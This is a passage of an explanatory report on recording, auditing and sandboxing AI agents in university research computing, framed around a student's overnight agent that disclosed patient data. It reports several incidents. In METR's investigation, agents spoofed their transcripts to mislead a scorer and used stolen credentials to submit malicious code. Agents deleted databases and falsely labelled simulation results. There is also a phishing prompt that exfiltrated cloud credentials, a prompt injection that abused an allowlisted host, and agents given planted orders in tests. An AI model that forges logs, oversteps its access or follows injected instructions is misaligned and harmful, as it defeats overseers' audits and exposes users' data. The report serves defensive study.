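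Two METR employees and a contractor worked on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them the transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. The investigators assembled these entries into more than 70,000 messages and files, then traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI could retrieve.

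The AI agents that did most of the reading ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They often managed other agents and picked out passages for people to inspect. The work used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow.

The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One missed much of the data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The same model had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR saw no case of it lying in the analysis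 but couldn't rule this out.

To estimate how much was missing, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest was lost when the agents' computing environments reset, which erased the most recent part of a transcript.

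Some of the surviving records were false. The agents believed the benchmark's scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while another ran. In one trial, the transcript contains a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found false entries like this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of them were small, obvious tests, but METR's automatic search missed some cases, and a skilful forgery would be harder to spot. An auditor can rely on a tool-call log only if the agent cannot interfere with the software that runs and records the calls.

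OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had developed in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry covering such causes could take weeks or months. The university's data officer has far fewer resources but only has to account for what one agent did in one night.

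### Record rules written for people

Regulated laboratories have long had to prove who did what and when. Inspectors expect every entry to be attributable to a person, made at the time of the work, and either original or a true copy. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that timestamp every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure earlier entries. An electronic signature must belong to one individual, and the signed record must show that person's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

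The European Union's equivalent for drug manufacturers is Annex 11 to its guide on good manufacturing practice. Under the 2011 version, data systems should record who entered, changed, confirmed or deleted data, and when. Manufacturers should consider keeping an automatic trail of important changes and deletions, and should document the reason for each one and review the trail regularly.

These rules don't cover most university research, including the student's analysis. They would matter if a company later used the results to support a new drug, and they are a useful standard even where nobody enforces them.

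When an agent works under the student's account, log entries no longer show who acted. Every command is recorded under the student's name, even though the student was asleep when it ran. Signatures are a bigger problem, because if the agent could use the student's saved credentials to sign a record, the signature would certify a review that nobody had done.

Requiring a reason for each change is also less useful when an agent makes the changes. Having to explain why they excluded a sample may make a person reconsider, but an agent can write a plausible reason for every exclusion in seconds, and that reason may not be what led to the choice. Regular review also becomes harder because an agent can produce more entries in a night than a person would in weeks.

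Agents make it easier to record work as it happens, because software can save every command immediately. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want instruments to keep similar records as they collect data, including what automatic filtering removed and why, because nobody can examine a signal after the instrument has discarded it. The same reasoning applies to the temporary files that Claude Science clears after a few hours. If the agent used one of them to decide which cells to exclude, the laboratory should keep it.

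### Who answers for a step that nobody took

Suppose the officer establishes that the agent opened the cohort's table on its own initiative and sent five rows to Anthropic. The university would have to deal with the disclosure whoever was to blame, but it would be harder to say who was responsible, because no person chose to open the table.

Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, include such responsibility gaps among the risks of using agents. They suggest that a research team could appoint an "AI guarantor" to oversee AI-assisted work and take responsibility for its integrity. The officer would then at least have somebody to ask. But without time to examine the records and the authority to reject a result, the guarantor would only be agreeing in advance to take the blame.

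KQ2's *When an AI agent runs the analysis, who signs the record?* (2026), a post on a company's website, observes that often nobody signs because the software has no prompt for a signature. A signature box would be easy to add, but it would help only if signers had to state what they had checked, such as the corrected script or the list of folders the agent opened.

LUMI's rule that users answer for whatever their agents do is clear and gives people a reason to be careful. The student chose to leave an agent running overnight with an account that could read patient data. But other people also made decisions that led to the disclosure. A supervisor put the student on both projects, the university gave both projects the same account, and an administrator allowed the app to connect to the cluster.

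Anthropic's *Admin controls* describes an "auto mode" in Claude Science, in which the app checks actions for safety instead of asking the user about every step. This mode is on by default where an organisation allows it, so a student who never opened the settings may have approved much less of the night's work than the officer assumes.

It seems fairest to hold people responsible for their own decisions, whether that was granting access, starting the agent, letting it run unattended or accepting the result. The student would then answer for leaving the agent alone with the cohort, which is a real mistake, but not for reading patients' records out of curiosity. This works only if the records include people's decisions as well as the agent's commands.

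### A minimum record for the failed job

For a task as small as the student's, a useful record could be short, and software could collect most of it automatically.

| What to keep | In the student's case | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| **The task** | The exact request, including any folders the student ruled out | With the analysis |
| **The versions** | The model, the app, and the commit of each skill that ran | With the analysis |
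| **The commands** | Every command and job script, with the time and a label that distinguishes the agent from the student | On a server where neither the agent nor the student can change them |
| **The material read** | The conversation, and the path and hash of each file that the agent opened | On the same server, with restricted access |
| **The cluster's own records** | The scheduler's entries for both jobs, and the file-access log for the cohort's folder | With the computing centre |
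| **People's decisions** | Who approved the corrected job and when, and whether auto mode was on | With the commands |
| **The report** | The cause of the failure, the attempts that didn't work, any folders opened outside the project, and the name of whoever checked the result | With the analysis |

If the agent printed patients' rows, a complete copy of the conversation would contain them too, and the university would be storing controlled data in a second place. It would be safer to keep the cohort file's path and hash and the number of rows that entered the conversation, but not the rows themselves. The officer would still learn how much reached Anthropic, and could look up the rows in the original table if necessary.

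With these records, the officer could probably establish within a few hours what the agent opened and sent, and whether the student had ruled out the cohort's folder. Suppose the conversation also contained a stranger's advice to compare sample tables from other projects. The officer would know that the agent read the advice before it opened the table, but not whether it opened the table because of the advice. To test this, the university could repeat the task on a copy of the folders filled with invented patients, including the advice in only half the runs. It would need many runs, because the same model can choose differently each time.

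## How sandboxes, permissions and network limits contain an agent

Containment limits what an agent is able to do, so it can stop the student's agent from sending the patient cohort's rows to the model's provider. An audit can only show what the agent did after the rows have gone. The same barrier works whether the agent would have opened the cohort's table because of a malicious skill, a poisoned log or its own excessive persistence. Instructions in a prompt are weaker, and Charles University's *AI Interfaces for Chimera* calls them "soft limits" and warns users that they are never fully reliable.

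| Control | What it blocks | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| **File isolation** | Reading or changing files outside certain folders | Harm inside those folders; programs that run outside the sandbox |
| **Network allowlist** | Contact with any host that isn't on the list | Misuse of the hosts that are |
| **Narrow, short-lived credentials** | Use of a stolen key for another purpose, or after it expires | Harm within the key's purpose and lifetime |
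| **Approval prompts** | Actions that a person recognises as wrong | Actions that look reasonable, or requests that nobody reads |
| **Read-only folders** | Deletion or alteration of the data in them | Disclosure of the same data |
| **Backups** | Permanent loss | Disclosure, and anything newer than the last copy |

### Why a sandbox needs both file and network limits

When Claude Code runs a command in its sandbox, the operating system blocks any change to files outside the working folder. The limits also cover every program the command starts, so a skill's script can't escape them by calling another script. Network traffic can leave only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against the allowlist and asks the user about new ones.

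Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. With only file limits, an agent could send anything it can still read, such as an SSH key, to any host. If only network access were limited, the agent could get around that limit by altering a file that runs outside the sandbox. For example, it could add a command to the user's login settings that would run at the next login with the user's full network access.

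A sandbox also has to be in force before anything dangerous runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities that let a downloaded project run code as soon as someone opened it in Claude Code, before the app asked whether the user trusted the folder. Scientists open strangers' projects whenever they try to reproduce a paper. Anthropic fixed the problem by not reading a project's settings until the user agrees to trust the project. In the company's experience, operating systems' built-in isolation features have been dependable, but the newer software around them has failed.

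### Claude Science's default sandbox

By default, Claude Science blocks network connections from the agent's code except those to package sources, the scientific databases behind its built-in connectors, and any host that the user or institution has approved. On macOS and Linux, the code can write only to folders the user has granted, the app's own folders and temporary storage.

The sandbox protects most of the home directory, but what the agent's code can read elsewhere depends on the operating system. On Linux, it can read system folders and certain configuration files. On a Mac, it can read most places that the user's account can, including the shared folder, but not external drives in their usual location. On Windows, it can read the environment variables saved for the user's account, where many people keep their access keys. If the student had put a copy of the cohort's table in the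 shared folder on a Mac for a colleague to collect, the agent could read it without asking permission.

Anthropic warns users not to rely on the sandbox alone. It also tells them to keep the app up to date because new versions include sandbox fixes, which implies that older versions have gaps.

An institution can tighten the defaults by replacing each member's allowlist with its own list of up to 600 domains. The app then won't start new work on a computer where the sandbox is off. The institution can also have Python packages come from an internal mirror instead of the public source, which would let its staff check them first. Some of these restrictions hinder scientists. For example, blocking GitHub prevents the agent from publishing a folder there, but also from downloading the code behind a paper.

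Jobs on a cluster run outside the sandbox, and the only control Anthropic offers institutions over them is a switch that sets whether members can connect to such machines at all. The sandbox therefore protects the student's laptop reasonably well but does almost nothing to protect the cohort data on the cluster.

### Stolen keys and permitted hosts

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's staff with a phishing e-mail that asked a colleague to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the file holding the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran the prompt. When the company repeated it 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

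This is far higher than the success rates for prompt injection in the same company's tests, because the instruction came from the user. Training a model to reject instructions found in files and web pages gives little protection against an instruction the user enters. The result comes from a single well-made prompt, so it doesn't show how often phishing would work in general. But scientists often share prompts, and one from a tutorial or a collaborator could include the same step. Either hiding the credentials file or blocking the outside address would have prevented the theft, and a sandbox can do both.

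It is safer still if the agent never holds the real key. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent works with a credential that is valid only at a proxy. When the agent tries to push code to GitHub, the proxy checks the credential, confirms that the code is going to the permitted branch, then attaches the user's real token and forwards the request. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, similarly gives the agent's environment a limited token for one session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. An SSH key for a cluster, by contrast, usually gives access to the whole account until somebody removes it.

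An allowlist can still let data out through an approved address, as an outside researcher found in Cowork. The researcher put a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's access key into a folder that the agent could read. The agent followed the instructions, collected other files from the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account at Anthropic. Cowork must contact Anthropic to work, so the company's address was on the allowlist, and the proxy checked only the address. The proxy now also rejects any request that doesn't carry the session's own token.

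Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything anyone can do there. This matters for science because public code hosts and data archives often accept uploads as well as downloads.

### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Claude Code launched with little protection beyond asking the user to approve each risky action. It could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests. Within weeks, Anthropic was seeing approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

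Most of what a coding agent asks to do is fine, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful requests people approved, which would be a better measure. Still, someone who has found nothing wrong in the last fifty requests is unlikely to study the next one closely.

Sandboxing makes most permission prompts unnecessary. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut them by 84%, though that figure comes from a software company and doesn't show whether accidents also fell. A scientist whose agent mainly submits cluster jobs might see a much smaller reduction, because those jobs run outside the sandbox. The remaining prompts are more informative, since many of them appear when the agent tries to act outside the sandbox.

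Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They let it work and step in when it goes wrong. This is probably a better use of attention than reading every command, but it only works if someone is present and can tell from the commands that something is wrong. The student was asleep, and many scientists can't read the commands. Anthropic gave up on this approach for Cowork because it didn't think office workers should have to judge whether a command that finds and deletes files is safe.

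Software can also approve an agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen. It is useful as a second layer for an agent that already works inside a sandbox, but it misses too many actions to replace the sandbox if the agent can access data from a patient cohort.

### What computing centres offer

On Charles University's Chimera cluster in Prague, scientists can start Claude Science with its sandbox or with the tools for operating the cluster, but not with both in one session. The university's *Claude Science SANDBOX on Chimera* explains that the cluster tools have to start outside programs, which the sandbox doesn't permit. The two versions keep separate profiles, so work begun in one isn't visible in the other. The student needs the cluster tools, so she or he has to use the version without the sandbox.

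Charles University offers partial protection by letting scientists connect an agent on their own computer to a set of guarded tools instead of a full command line. These tools can read the user's job logs, submit jobs through approved routes and handle files in the user's own work area, but can't touch other people's jobs. With only these tools, the student's agent could diagnose the failure but would have no general way to search the cluster. The university warns that the tools are not a security sandbox. The companion tool for compressing files accepts paths outside the work area and relies on the account's permissions, so it might be able to copy the cohort unless an administrator has protected that folder. This protection also fails if the agent can use the student's SSH key directly.

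ChimeraSandbox, the university's experimental option, has fewer of these guards, despite its name. It gives the agent a command line inside a container, a package of software that runs with its own view of the file system. Commands run with the permissions of the user's account, and the container's project folder holds the user's real files.

Containers often give users false confidence. Purdue RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations*, from the computing centre at Purdue University in Indiana, states that running an agent in a container does not sandbox it on the centre's systems. The centre uses Apptainer, container software made for shared clusters, and has set it up to make each user's home directory, scratch space and project storage available inside every container. Ordinary jobs need this access, but it also lets an agent change or delete those files exactly as it could outside the container,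 including any in folders the scientist forgot were available.

Scientists at Purdue can turn these connections off and add back only the folders a task needs. The sandboxes that come with coding agents are often unavailable on the login nodes, so Purdue RCAC tells users to treat the agent's permission settings as the main control. It suggests giving the agent more freedom to write and debug analysis code, where mistakes usually do little harm, and reviewing every command that moves data, deletes it or cancels jobs. In the student's task, the agent would move from the first kind of work to the second when it resubmits the job.

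The guidance for the LUMI supercomputer is adapted from Aalto University's. Both tell users to keep sensitive data away from agents and practise with synthetic data instead. Both advise against giving an agent Git credentials. They also warn about missing backups, since Aalto does not back up its scratch storage and LUMI does not back up any of its file systems. Both recommend containers, but a container protects important folders only if they are left out of it.

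LUMI forbids users to share credentials, including with agents on computers they don't control. A student may run an agent on a laptop that holds an SSH key for LUMI, but may not give the key to an agent hosted on somebody else's servers. This protects the key but doesn't limit what an agent on the laptop can do with it. Aalto Scientific Computing gives more practical help. It provides a tool that runs agents in a container with restricted access, and tells users to test what their settings block. It also offers sensible rules to paste into an agent's instructions, such as asking before it submits a job or deletes a file, but these are soft limits that the agent can ignore.

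Some centres ban autonomous agent workflows. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* prohibits letting an agent take repeated actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. A researcher there could not, for example, leave an agent to repair a job overnight. In *Hello Computer*, a talk for people who run research computing, Lentner (2026) describes Purdue's position as "Proactive engagement, not prohibition".

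### A security runtime for cluster jobs

Most of these controls act before a job starts. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, Metere (2026) surveyed 23 systems that connect agents to clusters or restrict what agents do, and found none that supervised a running job. Metere's proposal, published in October, is meant to fill that gap. Metere's company sells the security device at the centre of the proposal, although most of the software is open source.

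The system first passes each command that would start a job to a program called a launch gate, which reads the command as text and compares it with the site's policy. The policy can list the permitted programs and cap the size and duration of a job. The gate refuses any command it can't fully interpret. It is "deterministic" in the sense that it uses no language model, so an attacker can't use persuasive wording to get an exception, and an auditor can later work out why it allowed a given command.

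After the job starts, a supervisor monitors each of its parallel processes. Every machine has a device that holds a secret key and detects tampering. The supervisor regularly sends a report signed with that key to a group of coordinators, programs that must agree on which processes may keep running. In return, the process gets a lease, a permission that expires within seconds unless the coordinators renew it. The supervisor checks ten times a second, pausing the process if the lease has expired, resuming it if a new one arrives, and killing it if the device reports tampering.

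Metere tested the system on a molecular simulation with 16 processes, in 11 attack scenarios and one undisturbed run, and all ended as intended. When an attack shut down two of the four coordinators, every process paused within about three seconds and continued after the coordinators came back. When Metere unplugged the security device in a separate test, the first process stopped 0.3 seconds later.

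Another set of tests used 16 agents running Gemma 4, a small model. In each run, four of the agents received planted orders to start a job far larger than the policy allowed and to make an archive of the user's home directory. Over five runs, they tried to carry out such orders 24 times. The gate refused all 24 attempts and allowed all 108 legitimate launches. This is limited evidence of how well the gate would protect a working laboratory, because the policy permitted only one program, running as a single process. A laboratory's policy would have to permit many more, and attackers could look for harmful uses of those.

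Supervision didn't measurably slow the simulation, but it added about three seconds to the start of each job. In a test lasting under 13 seconds, that was a fifth of the running time, and in an hour-long job it would be less than 0.1%. A cluster would also need a device on every machine for full protection, and scientists would have to rewrite commands that the gate couldn't interpret. All the measurements come from one computer, so the overhead on a real cluster could be higher.

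The supervisor doesn't check what a job reads or whether its result is right. In one run, the gate approved every legitimate launch, but only 5 of the 16 agents reported a pressure that matched their own simulation to within 1%. In another run, 12 agents ran the simulation at its default temperature and labelled the results with the temperature they had been assigned. Metere acknowledges this limit and recommends that laboratories recompute important results from the program's own output.

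In the student's case, the system would stop an agent from flooding the queue with pointless jobs. It would not protect the cohort, because an agent can open a table without starting a job, and a permitted program could read the table during an approved job. Other controls on the agent's ordinary commands would be needed to protect the cohort.

### Safeguards before autonomy, or quick access

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, argue that scientists should put controlling risk ahead of making agents more autonomous. They propose that users train and pass a test to get a licence, that the system record every session under the licence holder's name, and that a committee review research with agents much as committees review clinical studies. They also suggest that a panel of experts might approve each use of a critical tool. The 2025 version, *Risks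 of AI scientists*, leaves more of the oversight to institutions and adds a proposal to start agents on low-risk tasks and give them more freedom as they prove safe. They acknowledge in this version that more thorough checks slow the work down.

Google DeepMind argues in its 2026 essay that researchers should choose their own agents "without excessive approvals or complex procurement". This argument is about how laboratories select tools, not about whether an agent's actions should need approval. Google DeepMind also wants privacy and auditing built into any system that gives agents sensitive data. A university could let scientists pick an agent in an afternoon and still keep every agent away from patient records. Google DeepMind's disagreement with Tang and colleagues is over whether a scientist should need a licence or a committee's permission to begin.

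The evidence supports Tang and colleagues' general point. Agents with broad access have deleted live databases and attacked outsiders while trying to finish ordinary or badly designed tasks, and a scientist who can't read code can't properly supervise one. Their specific remedies look weaker. The people whose agents caused the most serious incidents worked at AI companies and a government safety institute, and would have passed any licensing test. Requiring approval for each use of a critical tool risks causing the same fatigue that Anthropic saw, unless such uses are rare, like using up a patient's only biopsy. The gradual approach is more promising because it gives people fewer decisions to make.

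Arizona's ban has the same problem. It would have prevented the overnight disclosure if the student had obeyed it. During the day, though, its protection depends on the student reading each request, and a request to compare two sample tables looks reasonable.

Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in easy access, but it is probably right that slow approval would not keep agents out. Aalto Scientific Computing says there are no officially approved ways to use agents on the university's systems, and it wrote its guidance because people there were using them anyway. Scientists who can't get a tool through the university may turn to a personal subscription, over which the university has less control. But letting scientists choose freely is also risky, because tools differ in how long the provider keeps data, whether the agent has a sandbox and where its skills come from, and few scientists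 can assess all of that alone.

A university could largely meet both demands by offering a few ready-made setups that its staff have checked. Scientists could start one without asking, and would need permission only to go beyond it. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Google DeepMind gives accident rates that could show whether strict or permissive institutions do better, so the case for this compromise rests only on how the controls work.

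### Controls for the failed job

The student's task needs only modest controls. Before leaving, the student saves the scheduler's record of the failed job in the project folder and starts the agent in an Apptainer container with the default folders disconnected. The container includes the sequencing project as a read-only folder, plus an empty folder where the agent can write its report and a corrected script. It doesn't include the home directory or the cohort. The agent needs no SSH key, and the only outside host it has to contact is the model's provider. If the cluster can't limit network access to that host, the limits on file access still restrict what the agent could send.

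The agent can search the whole project for the missing sample sheet without asking permission. If the sheet is outside the project, the agent has to stop and leave a note. In the morning, the student reads the corrected script and submits it with a time limit. This replaces a night of approval prompts with one decision the student can judge, since the script should differ from the old one by a single path. It also means the analysis finishes a day later than it might have.

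The read-only folder protects the original data from the agent, but the results still need a backup because the new job will write them to storage that may not have one. The backup should be somewhere that neither the agent nor the job can change, unlike the ones PocketOS lost.

Setting up such a container is awkward for a first-time user, so the computing centre should provide it as a launcher, as Charles University does with its two versions of Claude Science.

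The largest remaining risk is the job itself, because it runs outside the container under the student's account, which can still read the cohort. A poisoned log could lead the agent to write a script that corrects the path and also copies other projects' sample tables to shared scratch space. The student might see the right correction near the top and submit the script without reading the rest. Running the job in the same kind of container would remove most of this risk. It would not stop the agent from loosening the filter that removes damaged cells, because the agent must be able to edit that script. The student would have to notice that change.
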